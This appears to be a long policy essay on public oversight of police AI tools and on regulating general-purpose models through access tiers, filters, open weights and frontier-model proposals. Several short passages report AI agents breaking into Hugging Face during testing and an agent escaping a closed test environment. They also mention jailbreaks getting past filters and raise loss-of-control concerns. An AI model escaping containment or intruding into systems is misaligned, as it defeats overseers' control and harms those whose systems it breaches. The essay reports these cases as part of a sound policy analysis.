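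In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky took a similar view, ruling that police may not arrest someone based on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The judge let Alain Vizcay Osorio's lawsuit proceed against a detective whose department's policy already said that facial recognition could only provide leads. The detective denies wrongdoing.

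### Could software predict crime?

In the 2010s many police forces tried to predict where crimes would happen or who would commit them. Shreveport, Louisiana, tested a model built by its own police department in 2012, in one of the first randomised trials of this approach. Researchers from the RAND Corporation grouped six districts by crime level and randomly chose three to use the forecasts for seven months, while the other three used ordinary maps of recent crime. The researchers found no statistically significant difference in property crime. With only six districts, they could have missed a modest benefit, and commanders did not consistently carry out the planned patrols.

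In a Los Angeles trial, officers in three divisions received patrol maps made by either the department's analysts or an algorithm, chosen at random each day. The algorithm was adapted from earthquake research and assumes that one crime briefly raises the risk of others nearby. George Mohler and colleagues reported in 2015 that patrols guided by the algorithm reduced crime by an average of 7.4%, while the analysts' maps had no significant effect. But some of the researchers had helped found PredPol, the company that sold the method. The police department's inspector general later could not determine whether the software had reduced crime, and the department dropped it in 2020, citing cost.

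In 2013, Chicago used a model developed with a local university to list 426 people at high risk of being involved in a shooting. RAND researchers found that people on the list were just as likely to be victims of a shooting as similar people who were not on it, but more likely to be arrested for one. Officers had little guidance on how to help the people listed, and may have used the list to look for suspects. The city stopped using the list in 2019.

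The Markup, a news organisation, checked 23,631 predictions that PredPol's software made for Plainfield, New Jersey, in 2018. Fewer than 100 matched a crime of the predicted type later reported in the predicted place. Serious crimes are rare, so even a good forecast for one small area during one shift will usually be wrong. A fairer test would have compared the predictions with random locations or an analyst's map. Plainfield's police said they hardly used the software.

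Shreveport and Chicago did not rely on a commercial vendor's secret formula, and their results were no better than PredPol's. The main problems were weak predictions and no useful plan for acting on them.

PredPol, by then called Geolitica, closed at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, which sells gunshot detectors, hired Geolitica's engineers, acquired some of its patents and still sells patrol-planning software. Many police forces have turned to tools that look for a particular person or vehicle, such as facial recognition, number-plate networks and "real-time crime centres" that combine camera feeds in one room. But forecasting continues, and in August 2025 the British government announced funding for a crime map that would use AI to predict where offences are likely.

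### Who wrote the police report?

Axon's Draft One drafts police reports, which officers then edit and sign. Its main selling point is saving time. Ian Adams and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial with 85 officers in Manchester, New Hampshire, published in a 2025 journal volume. Officers who had the software did not finish their reports faster. Police in Anchorage, Alaska, also found no significant time saving in a three-month trial and decided not to buy it. Some other departments say it saves them a lot of time, but they did not compare randomly assigned groups.

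A draft can also contain strange mistakes. In a trial in Heber City, Utah, reported in January 2026, software wrote that an officer had turned into a frog, apparently because the film *The Princess and the Frog* was playing in the background. Any officer would notice that mistake, but could much more easily miss a sentence that attributes a threat to the wrong person, especially at the end of a long shift.

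Axon's design made such errors harder to trace. In July 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reported that Draft One did not keep its original draft. If an officer's testimony later contradicted the report, the officer could blame the software and a defence lawyer could not check that claim. An Axon product manager had said the company wanted to spare its customers "disclosure headaches". Axon, as the private owner, was responsible for this fault, but police could have refused to buy the product until Axon changed it. A publicly owned vendor might also have been just as eager to please them.

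Officers can also use a general-purpose model directly, without a police product. In November 2025 Judge Sara Ellis, hearing a case about immigration agents' use of force in Chicago, noted that one agent had given ChatGPT a brief sentence and some images and asked it to write a report. She thought this undermined the credibility of the agents' reports and might explain why they did not match the body-camera footage. ChatGPT had no information about what happened beyond what the agent gave it, so the agent was to blame for asking it to write the report.

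### Immigration enforcement

Since 2025, US immigration agents have used an app called Mobile Fortify to scan people's faces in the street and compare them with government photographs. In January 2026, the Department of Homeland Security named NEC as the vendor, and 404 Media reported that the app had given two different wrong names for a woman whom agents detained in Oregon. According to Representative Bennie Thompson, officials had told Congress that agents could treat a match as "definitive" and ignore a birth certificate showing that someone was American. No accuracy rate could justify that rule, which the agency made and which had nothing to do with NEC's ownership of the technology.

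Palantir supplies a tool called ELITE, which maps possible deportation targets and scores how likely each person's address is to be current. 404 Media reported that it draws on data from other government departments, including the health department. The score may help agents avoid raiding the wrong house, but people who gave their address to get medical care could not have expected this use. The same objection would apply to a state-built tool that used the same data.

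Private ownership mattered more with Flock's number-plate network. In October 2025 researchers at the University of Washington reported that at least eight police agencies in the state had shared their cameras directly with the Border Patrol that year. The Border Patrol also appeared to have searched the data of at least ten others that had not explicitly agreed. In August, after earlier denials, Flock's chief executive had acknowledged that the company was running pilot programmes with federal immigration agencies, which it then paused. The towns paid for the cameras, but Flock was technically able to give federal agents access to the network and to withdraw it.

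## Does public oversight of police AI work?

In some places, police need a judge's approval before they search a crowd for a face. In others, a senior officer can approve the search, and outsiders can only inspect the results or sue. The table compares six sets of rules.

| Rules | Who approves | Who inspects | What becomes public | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU rule on live facial recognition | A judge or independent authority, for each use | National regulators | Annual totals | Regulators can act, and fines are possible |
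| England and Wales today | A senior police officer | Data protection regulator, police inspectors | Forces' policies and results | A regulator's order or a lawsuit |
| UK government's plan | Not yet settled | A new watchdog | Not yet settled | A court could ban a force from using the tool |
| US federal agencies | The agency itself | Mainly the agency itself | A list of AI uses | The agency should stop using the tool |
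| US council-approval ordinances | The elected council | The council, sometimes with a privacy board | Use policies, annual reports | Often a lawsuit |
| New York City's POST Act | The police | The city's inspector general for the police | Use policies, audits | Recommendations |

### Europe's rule on live facial recognition

Article 5 of the EU AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*, bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, with three exceptions. Police may use it to search for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may use it to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life, or a terrorist attack. They may also use it to look for someone suspected or convicted of a crime on the act's list, such as murder, rape or armed robbery, if the crime carries a maximum sentence of at least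 four years.

Suppose police want to find a suspected kidnapper at a railway station. EDRi's *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act* explains that such searches are in effect banned unless the country has passed a law allowing them. The police must also assess the effect on people's rights and register the system. They then ask a judge or an independent authority, which must limit the search to the time, place and people strictly necessary. In an emergency they can start the search and apply within 24 hours, but if they are refused, they must stop at once and delete everything they collected. Even with approval, they can't take action against someone based solely on the software's output.

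The same article bans software that predicts whether someone will commit a crime based solely on their profile or personality. It also bans building face databases by indiscriminately copying photographs from the internet, as Clearview AI did. These rules have applied since February 2025. Regulators have been able to enforce them since August 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. But the act lets each country decide whether to fine its public bodies, so a police force might escape a fine for a breach that would cost a company millions.

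The rule also depends on governments that may want to evade it. In March 2025 Hungary's parliament banned Pride marches and extended police facial recognition to minor offences, including attending a banned march. Digital rights groups argued that this broke the AI Act. According to an article on Verfassungsblog, a constitutional law site, the rule's wording is also weak because it lets police search for "targeted" individuals, a vague term that could include people nobody suspects of a crime.

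Most other police AI, including retrospective facial recognition, falls under the act's "high-risk" rules. Developers will have to test these tools, document how they work and design them so that people can supervise them. The rules were due to apply in August 2026, but a July amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make older systems comply.

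Under the postponed rules, police who run a retrospective search for a particular suspect will have to request approval beforehand or within 48 hours. They won't need approval when they first identify an unknown suspect from evidence of the crime. That exception would cover many searches like those behind the American wrongful arrests, which began when software gave police the wrong name.

### Britain's rules since Bridges

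South Wales Police scanned Ed Bridges's face in a Cardiff shopping street in 2017 and, he believed, again at a protest outside an arms fair in 2018. He sued, and in August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled in his favour in *Bridges v South Wales Police*. The court found that the force's policies left officers too free to choose whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras, that its data protection assessment was inadequate, and that it had never properly checked whether the software was biased by race or sex.

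NEC, the supplier, had refused to reveal details of its training data because they were commercially confidential. The judges thought this might be understandable but held that the force still had its own legal duty to check for bias. A police force in England or Wales therefore cannot use a vendor's secrecy as an excuse for not checking.

The ruling led the force to rewrite its policies and, with the Metropolitan Police, to commission the National Physical Laboratory's accuracy tests, published in 2023. But the court did not ban live facial recognition, and it thought the intrusion on Bridges was proportionate to the benefits. Police then wrote most of the detailed rules themselves. The High Court has since rejected a challenge to the Met's policy.

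Big Brother Watch (2026) complained that facial recognition had spread without specific legislation. The government partly agreed. In the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published on 4 November, it promised a law, a code of practice and independent tests for bias. Police would have to show that their use of the technology was proportionate and based on intelligence that wanted people might be in the area. In extreme cases, a new watchdog could ask a court to stop a force from using it.

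The power to seek an injunction would improve on advice that police can ignore. The promised bias tests are less impressive, because police leaders already knew the national retrospective system was biased when they lowered its threshold again to get more leads. A watchdog would need the power to overrule such a decision.

William Webster, the government's biometrics commissioner, welcomed the plan but points out in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) that it does not say who will judge whether a particular use is acceptable, what proportionality will mean, or whether the watchdog will have enough money. He had seen police forces use live facial recognition in different ways, an inconsistency that national rules could correct. By 17 November, ministers had not put the Police Reform Bill before Parliament.

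### Rules in the United States

No federal statute sets general rules for police AI. In April 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies to apply extra safeguards to "high-impact" AI, which includes many law enforcement uses. Agencies must test such a system before using it, assess its effects, train its operators and give people a way to contest decisions. They must stop using a system that does not comply, but their own senior AI officials can grant waivers.

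Mobile Fortify, the face-scanning app that immigration agents use on the street, shows the weakness of this arrangement. In January 2026 the Department of Homeland Security listed the app as high-impact and already in use, though its immigration enforcement agency had not finished assessing the app's effects. Agencies had until April to comply, so this was not necessarily a breach. But agents had been scanning people since the previous year, and nobody outside the executive branch had to approve the app.

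The memo does not bind local police, who must follow state and city laws instead. Maryland limits facial recognition to listed crimes, and a match cannot be the only basis for an arrest. Washington state generally requires a warrant before police use facial recognition to track someone continuously. Utah requires police to disclose when AI helped write a report. Since January 2026, California has required police to disclose this and to keep the first AI draft, which addresses the fault in Axon's Draft One.

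About two dozen cities and counties require their elected council to approve surveillance tools. Santa Clara County, California, was the first, in 2016. In Oakland, police submit a proposed policy and a report on the tool's likely effects. A citizens' privacy commission advises the council, which then votes. The police report each year on how they used the tool.

A council can approve a tool against that advice, as Oakland's did in December 2025 when it voted for a new contract with Flock Safety, the number-plate camera company. The procedure still helped, because residents could read the proposal, argue against it and see how each member voted.

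These laws also depend on officials knowing what they have bought. In a 2019 study of Seattle's ordinance, Meg Young, Michael Katell and P. M. Krafft found that city employees sometimes did not realise that a surveillance tool relied on algorithms. An official who doesn't know this is unlikely to ask the vendor for error rates, so the council would vote without seeing them.

Some places have loosened their rules. Virginia largely banned local police from using facial recognition in 2021, then allowed it again in 2022 if the software was at least 98% accurate in federal tests. That standard excludes poor software but can't prevent an officer from treating a lookalike as the culprit. New Orleans also lifted most of its ban in 2022, after a rise in violent crime. In March 2024, San Francisco's voters let police try new surveillance tools for a year before asking the city's Board of Supervisors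 to approve a policy.

### What audits found in New York

New York's POST Act of 2020 requires the New York Police Department (NYPD) to publish a policy for each surveillance technology, at least 90 days before it starts using a new one. The act does not require council approval. An inspector general checks every year whether the department follows its policies.

The first audit failed because the policies were too vague to check. The NYC Department of Investigation's *An Assessment of NYPD’s Response to the POST Act* (2022) found the same standard wording in many of the 36 policies. The policies often did not name the agencies that could see the data or state how long the police would keep it. Only five discussed whether the technology itself might affect some groups more than others. The police had still mostly met the act's minimum requirements, because the act required them to address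 only the effects of the written policy.

The NYPD had also covered several technologies with a single policy, arguing that tools with similar functions did not need separate policies. The inspector general disagreed, because the police could add a new device to an existing group and start using it without giving the 90 days' notice. The department had shown the inspectors a list of its technologies, but the list did not explain what each one could do.

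The NYPD was slow to change this. In May 2024 the inspector general found that the department still covered Digidog, a remote-controlled robot, under a policy for "situational awareness cameras", according to City & State (2024). In December 2024 a report on drones found that the police had not followed their own supervision rules. The drone policy also left out some capabilities, including a device for breaking glass, amNewYork reported.

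*Above the Law* (2021), a campaign group's study, found that the NYPD's reports disclosed far less than those from other departments with surveillance oversight laws. This suggests the problem was partly the department's attitude, although many of the other departments' laws also let a council refuse a tool.

The New York police accepted 21 of the 24 recommendations that the inspector general made in 2024, according to the NYC Department of Investigation. *NYPD accepts majority of oversight recommendations* (Amsterdam News, 2025) reported that these included all ten on drones but only five of seven from another POST Act report. The council amended the act in 2025, and the police revised their facial recognition policy in February 2026 to comply.

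It is harder to show that officers behave differently. In August 2025 the Legal Aid Society, which represents many of the city's defendants, asked the inspector general to investigate breaches of the facial recognition policy (*Violations of NYPD’s Facial Recognition Policies*, 2025). The department has also resisted requests for documents. *The Fight to Release 125,000 NYPD Surveillance Records* (Pinto, 2026) reports that its commissioner faced a possible contempt finding in October 2026, after years of litigation over the records. A new watchdog report on the department's use of facial recognition followed within weeks (The Chief, *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report*, 2026).

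Audits took years to make the NYPD's policies more informative, and there is little evidence so far that the audits have prevented misuse. An inspector who can only recommend changes has to wait for the police to agree or for the council to pass another law.

### Borrowing another agency's system

Police can get around a limit on their own tools by asking someone else to run the search. According to the NYPD's *Facial Recognition* (2026), the department compares images with a gallery of arrest and parole photographs. The City, a local news site, reported in 2025 that a detective trying to identify a student protester got the student's name from a fire marshal, who had searched Clearview AI's much larger database. A judge dismissed the case against the student that June.

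The Washington Post found similar requests in cities that had banned facial recognition. Austin police had received results of at least 13 searches from a neighbouring force since the city's 2020 ban, and San Francisco police had asked other agencies for at least five searches. San Francisco's ordinance already covered information from other agencies' searches, so better wording would not have helped. A police spokesperson admitted that the requests broke the law, but the city imposed no penalty.

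When New Orleans lifted its ban on facial recognition in 2022, it allowed police to use the technology only to look for particular suspects in violent crimes. Officers had to send their requests to a state centre and report the results to the city council. From early 2023, however, many officers also received live facial recognition alerts on their phones from Project NOLA, a nonprofit with its own private camera network. Reports to the council omitted the resulting arrests. The police chief paused the alerts in April 2025, shortly before the Washington Post revealed them.

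These cases came to light mainly through the work of journalists and defence lawyers, not official inspectors. An inspector who examined only a force's own software would have missed them. It would be more effective to make police record every facial recognition result they use, whoever ran the search, and to let courts exclude evidence from forbidden searches.

In 2021 Sweden's data protection authority fined the national police about €250,000 because officers had used Clearview AI without authorisation. It also ordered the police to train their staff and, where secrecy rules allowed, to tell the people they had searched for. The fine was small for a national force, but the authority had the power to investigate the police and order them to change their practices.

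### Should police build their own tools?

The NYPD has built some of its own software. Patternizr, which its analysts have used since December 2016, compares a burglary, robbery or theft with earlier ones to find crimes that the same person may have committed. The developers left out suspects' race and sex and published an account of how the program works. An outside expert could learn much more about Patternizr from that account than Eric Loomis could learn about the commercial program that scored him before his sentencing.

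But the account did not appear until 2019, more than two years after analysts started using Patternizr. The department owned the program and could have described it at any time, but no rule required it to do so. Public ownership therefore only meant that the police, rather than a vendor, kept the information secret.

A British project gives a better reason to build tools publicly. West Midlands Police led a Home Office-funded project, with help from the consultancy Accenture, to predict who would commit serious violence with a gun or knife. Early tests suggested accuracy of up to 75% in the West Midlands. Then the team found an error in how it had prepared the data, and the figure fell below 20%. The force's independent ethics committee, which had been reviewing the project and publishing its papers, refused to support the tool in 2020. Police never used it in operations.

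The committee could only advise, so it needed a force willing to listen. It also had to see the work before anyone depended on it. A vendor with a product to sell might have been slower to reveal such an error, though a contract can require vendors to share their test results. A public team that wants to save its project may also hide bad results.

Durham's police controlled the model they built with University of Cambridge researchers to predict whether arrested people would reoffend, but they had to buy part of the data. At first the tool used postcode profiles from Experian, a credit-reference company, which classified households by their supposed habits. The force dropped this data after criticism and stopped using the tool in 2020.

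For most forces, building everything themselves would be a poor use of money. A town with 40 officers cannot employ a team to develop and test facial recognition software. A national police body could test the software for every force, and contracts could require vendors to give each force its records in a usable format and let inspectors see the logs. In 2022, New York's inspector general asked for the data access and storage terms in vendors' contracts, a much cheaper measure than replacing the vendors.

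### Do controls cost arrests?

Police argue, with some truth, that rules like Europe's would let dangerous people go free. In 2024 Thaddeus Johnson and colleagues compared 268 American cities over more than two decades and found that after police adopted facial recognition, violent crime and homicide fell relative to other cities. Police departments do not choose at random when to buy new technology, so other changes may explain part of the result.

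The two systems in New Orleans offer a rough comparison. Politico found that from October 2022 to August 2023, police made 15 searches through the official route. Nine found no match, three of the six matches were wrong, and police made one arrest. Project NOLA says its live alerts contributed to at least 34 arrests in about two years. Its unofficial system seems to have produced far more arrests, but without proper records nobody can say how many people officers wrongly stopped or how many suspects they would have caught anyway.

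At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, British police used facial recognition to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven for breaching court orders or notification rules, according to the Home Office. Under the EU rule, police could not have searched for people merely because they were on the register, so they would probably not have made those seven arrests.

The Croydon pilot's 173 arrests included suspects wanted for rape and kidnap. The EU rule could let police search for such suspects with a judge's approval, but not for people wanted for shoplifting. The Home Office does not break down the arrests by offence, so nobody can calculate from its figures how many the rule would have prevented. It should publish that breakdown before Parliament decides which crimes to include.

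Limits on whom police may look for are the controls most likely to prevent arrests. Requiring approval in advance should prevent fewer arrests, because police usually plan live deployments and could apply to a judge while preparing the watchlist. Keeping search logs or the first drafts of reports takes some staff time but does not stop an officer from arresting anyone.

Detroit provides an example of a rule requiring more evidence. To settle Robert Williams's lawsuit over his wrongful arrest, the city agreed in 2024 that police would not arrest anyone based solely on a facial recognition match, or on a match followed by a photo line-up. A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years. Detectives may sometimes need another day to check a suspect's phone records or alibi, and a guilty person could escape in that time. In Williams's case, the extra work would probably have prevented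 the wrongful arrest.

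## Can oversight be limited to a few uses of a general-purpose model?

Special rules for military and police uses of AI work only if officials can separate those uses from all the others. This is difficult with a general-purpose model, because the same weights may be used to answer a student's question, draft a police report and help plan an air strike. The hardest objection to partial public oversight is that if the weights could guide someone through making a pathogen, rules for soldiers and police officers would not reduce that danger.

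### The model, the deployment and the decision

Oversight of the model concerns what the weights can do. Officials would test them regardless of who the customers were, preferably before release. Oversight of the deployment concerns the product built around the weights, including who may use it, which requests its filters block and what records its servers keep. Oversight of the decision concerns what a person does with the model's answer, such as making an arrest, and who can challenge that action.

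Safeguards at one level do not make up for a failure at another. A thoroughly tested model can still be used in a product that discards the model's first drafts, as Axon's report-writing software did. An agency can log every recommendation and still let an officer approve each strike after 20 seconds.

### One model in three settings

In a hypothetical case, an AI company sells the same model to three customers. A student asks the company's public app how nerve agents affect the body. A police officer uses a vendor's report-writing program, which sends the transcript of a body camera recording to the model through a cloud provider. A military planner uses a copy on a classified network to compare reports about a suspected missile depot and suggest when to strike it. The table shows who could normally check each use in the United States.

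| | Student's question | Police report | Strike plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | The AI company | The vendor, the police force and sometimes a defendant, through a court | The agency, inspectors with security clearances, congressional committees |
| Refuse | The AI company, through training and filters | The AI company, the vendor or the officer | The planner or commander; the AI company only through earlier training or contract terms |
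| Log | The AI company | The vendor and the police force | The agency |
| Stop | The AI company | The AI company, the vendor, the police chief, a city council or a court | The commander, the defence secretary or Congress |

The AI company has the most control when a student uses its model to write an essay and the least when the military uses it in a strike. Its safeguards therefore offer the least protection where the state is most likely to kill someone, so public inspectors have to do most of the checking there.

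Suppose a general-purpose model often presents guesses as facts. A student gets a wrong detail in an essay, a police report attributes a threat to the wrong man, and a military planner reads that a building is empty, based on one old report. A teacher, a police inspector and a military lawyer would each find a single mistake, while someone testing the model could find the fault that caused all three.

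Oversight limited to armies and police would miss other dangers entirely. A terrorist who wanted help with a nerve agent would probably open an ordinary account, as a student would. Rules about customers' uses also don't apply to a model without customers, which can still do harm. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were still being tested. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies can no longer safely release their most powerful internal models.

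Testing the model cannot replace rules on its use, because no test of the weights can show whether detectives will check an alibi, or whether a general will give officers a minute or an hour to consider each target.

### One model, two levels of access

AI companies already give different users different access to the same model. Anthropic has strictly limited the distribution of Mythos Preview since early April 2026, according to *Behold Mythos!*. The company initially thought no existing safeguards were good enough for a general release, but it launched a public version less than three months later (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026).

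From June, Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public and the less restricted Mythos 5 to selected partners, both built on the same base model, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. If a Fable user asked about a sensitive subject in cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the system could pass the question to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The system was supposed to tell the user when this happened, according to legost.in's blog post *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

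Anthropic kept this arrangement for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which it released on 9 November. Anyone can buy access to Fable 5.2, which Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes as the company's most capable model for technical work. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2, the same model with fewer restrictions.

Companies also divide access by offering governments separate versions of their models. Claude Gov, for example, is less likely than the ordinary version to refuse work with classified material. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) says that by November 2024 Claude was also available in Amazon's cloud regions for secret and top secret data.

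These arrangements show that a regulator can allow some users an ability while denying it to others. A hospital's security team, for example, could get help finding flaws in its software, while a stranger asking for the same help would be refused. But Fable and Mythos are the same model and differ only in the safeguards around it on Anthropic's servers. Someone who stole the weights could run the model without Fable's filters, and a good jailbreak might get past the filters without any theft.

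Anthropic also decides who qualifies for Mythos. If it turns down a university laboratory, no US statute gives the laboratory a right to appeal. A public regime could set the criteria for access and hear complaints, while the company continued to run the servers.

### How security rules affect civilians

Filters block many harmless requests because harmless requests are much more common than dangerous ones. Suppose users send 10 million biology questions in a day, and 100 of them come from people who want to make a weapon. A filter that blocks 99% of the dangerous questions and 1% of the harmless ones will block 99 dangerous questions and about 100,000 harmless ones.

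If a model received about 10 million harmless questions a day, a filter that wrongly blocked only 0.1% of them would still block about 10,000. Many of those would come from the biologists and doctors who have the most to gain from the model. These numbers are invented, but Anthropic has had to update Fable 5's biology safeguards to reduce false positives substantially.

Logging also affects civilians. According to legost.in, Anthropic introduced a 30-day retention period, for safety purposes, for business customers' traffic on models in the Mythos class. If a law firm asked Fable to summarise a client's file, a copy might stay on Anthropic's servers for a month, and police could try to get it with a warrant. A rule meant to catch hackers could therefore give agencies more to search, unless the law limited who could see the logs and why.

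Customers can also lose access entirely. In June, fears about hacking left every Fable customer without the model for two and a half weeks, including those who used it only for accounting or translation.

### Models that anyone can download

None of these filters, logs or access limits apply to someone who runs a downloaded model. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that on 3 December 2026 the best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American downloadable model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In October, the research group Epoch AI had estimated the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

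If Epoch's gap applied to Mythos Preview, then by October or November people could have downloaded a model about as good at hacking. Restricting Mythos would then have given defenders roughly half a year to repair their software. That delay is useful, but officials should treat limits on access as temporary and plan for when they stop working.

For a downloadable model, the best time for oversight is before release. In August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. It had first tested how dangerous an attacker could make the model by training versions of it on sensitive material so that they would stop refusing requests. According to Grogan, OpenAI decided that the benefits of publication outweighed the risk.

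This was a sensible test, but the company that wanted to publish the models also judged the result. A regulator could take over that judgement for American developers. With a Chinese model, it could only test the weights after publication and warn hospitals, banks and others about what attackers could now do.

### Agencies with their own copies

Grogan considers open weights the best arrangement for a government, because no supplier can withdraw them. An agency can run the model on a network with no outside connection, train it on secret data and change it at will. If an army used gpt-oss, OpenAI would not be involved and could not block any use of it.

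Giving an agency its own copy of a model solves the agency's problem with its supplier, but it also removes an outsider who might notice misuse. If an intelligence service used its copy to profile protesters, the only records would be the service's own, and nobody at an AI company could object. A company's objection was never a reliable protection, so legislators would have to make sure that inspectors could read those records.

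Grogan also argues that a government cannot verify a closed model, though it can inspect one whose weights it holds. Holding the weights does allow more thorough tests. But engineers cannot understand a model just by reading its weights, so an agency with a copy and no skilled testers would know little more about the model than before.

Another difficulty is that American defence contractors can, as Grogan points out, obtain Chinese models outside the checks that the government applies to domestic suppliers. A police vendor could likewise build its product on a Chinese model without telling the police force. An agency therefore needs to know which model and version is inside each product it buys.

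### Proposals that reach the model itself

On 30 November 2026, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, the company's chief executive outlined a federal law that would apply to frontier models regardless of who uses them. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a controlled pace for the frontier as a whole. Amodei rejects a general pause as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

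Under Amodei's plan, the government could block the training or release of a model. A company would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop the next one, according to VandeHei and Allen. Amodei wants to prevent full "recursive self-improvement", in which models build better models without human guidance. Rules that applied only to armies and police would not cover this use, because the user is the AI company itself.

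Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day wait voluntarily, less than a quarter of the shortest period Amodei suggests for the law. It also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its weights and improve the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches what people intend). Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" when American competitors are rarely more than a few months apart. This explains why he wants a law requiring his competitors to wait too.

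An American law would leave foreign developers free to continue. Kimi is about 90 days behind the best closed models, so a 90-day wait would be about as long as its lag, though the wait would slow research and not stop companies from selling what they had already built. Amodei's answer, in a September essay, is to seek coordination with China on safety while keeping export controls on chips.

OpenAI published its own proposal the same day, *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. They warn that people might be unable to control a system far beyond their understanding even if it were perfectly aligned. If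 so, the danger would come from the model's ability, regardless of who the customer was.

To measure that ability they suggest perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. For a text of N tokens, where p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first token that actually appeared, and so on:

Perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

If a model gives four successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, their product is 1/256 and the perplexity is 4, the same as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Lower perplexity is better.

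Perplexity is easy to measure but a poor guide to particular dangers. A company could spend months rewarding a model for breaking into computer systems, and the model might become a far better hacker while its perplexity hardly changed. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's scores on 4 December and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game.

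The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that OpenAI did not say where this limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Without these details, the proposal depends on companies keeping their word under pressure. In September, when one of its agents escaped from a closed test environment, OpenAI stopped work on its strongest models for a time, by its own account "at a real competitive cost". It deserves credit for the pause, but the competitive disadvantage is a reason to doubt that every competitor would do the same.

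Illinois, California and New York already have milder rules for the model itself, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Lotz reports that Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum and let states go further in most areas.

### Is this regulatory capture?

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the industry would shape the rules to protect itself. According to VandeHei and Allen, he described its requirements as "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and said they would not work for the many small custom models that businesses are building. If an audit cost $5 million, Anthropic could cover it with about an hour's revenue at the rate it reported in May, while a start-up with sales of $10 million would have to spend half that amount.

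This is a good objection to a law that covers every model, but a much weaker one to a law that covers only the developers of the most powerful models, which would not apply to a business that adapted a small model to read invoices. However, safety advocates have long worried about small models that people can download and strip of their safeguards. Legislators could exempt ordinary customisation but still regulate anyone who trained a model to be good at a specified dangerous task, such as designing pathogens.

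Some supporters of regulation share the suspicion. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, calls Trump a fool for saying no regulation is needed, but does not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. From the right, Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, argues that big business does not need to capture these regulations because it created them.

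Anthropic would lose valuable research time during a compulsory wait, which is some evidence that the plan isn't purely selfish. But the wait could also help the leaders stay ahead, because the companies just behind them would have to wait too. Evaluators who work inside a company every day may come to see its problems as its managers do. Officials could reduce these risks by writing the thresholds themselves, moving evaluators between companies and forbidding them to own shares in the companies they inspect.

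### Will states control only the strategic uses?

In his March 2026 preprint, Grogan argues that governments will take "control over strategic applications" of AI and leave much of the rest to the market, without needing to own the technology. His evidence is the history of nuclear technology, the internet, space launch, telecommunications and cryptography. In the United States, no private company may build nuclear weapons, the armed forces have classified networks separate from the internet, and rocket companies need licences. Phone companies must give the government access for national security purposes. He sees the same pattern in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, with the government deciding which suppliers may take part and on what terms.

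The pattern is real but less regular than Grogan suggests. The US government owned the country's nuclear fuel until 1964, so that case began with government ownership. Cryptography fits the pattern less well, because officials demanded access to encrypted messages in the 1990s but free encryption software spread beyond their reach. Grogan accepts that the government lost that fight, and model weights are as easy to copy as encryption software.

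Events since March also suggest that oversight may not stay limited to "strategic applications". Three months later, the Commerce Department's letter about Fable took a commercial product away from students and accountants as well as hackers. When officials think the model itself is dangerous, they will probably try to control it, whatever its customers use it for.

Grogan's prediction is also about the state's power over its suppliers. He treats the government's judgement of what is lawful as final, so his argument is of little help to someone an agency wrongly targets. A government could gain everything he expects and still have nobody checking how it used its copies.

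### What a workable partial regime would need

Partial oversight could work if it combined a small set of rules for the most powerful models with stricter rules for agencies that use force. The rules for models would apply regardless of the customer. Developers would have to protect their weights, contain their own experiments and let independent testers examine a model before the company used it widely in-house, sold it or published it. A regulator could delay any of these steps if it identified a specific danger under a published standard, and the developer could appeal to a court.

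The stricter rules would apply to the agency whether it rented a model, bought a vendor's product or ran a downloaded copy. The agency would have to record which version it used, keep logs that neither the supplier nor agency officers could delete, and name an official responsible for each serious decision. An inspector with the right security clearance would need the power to read the logs and suspend a use of the model. Even if a model had passed the regulator's tests, the agency would still have to test it for its own work.

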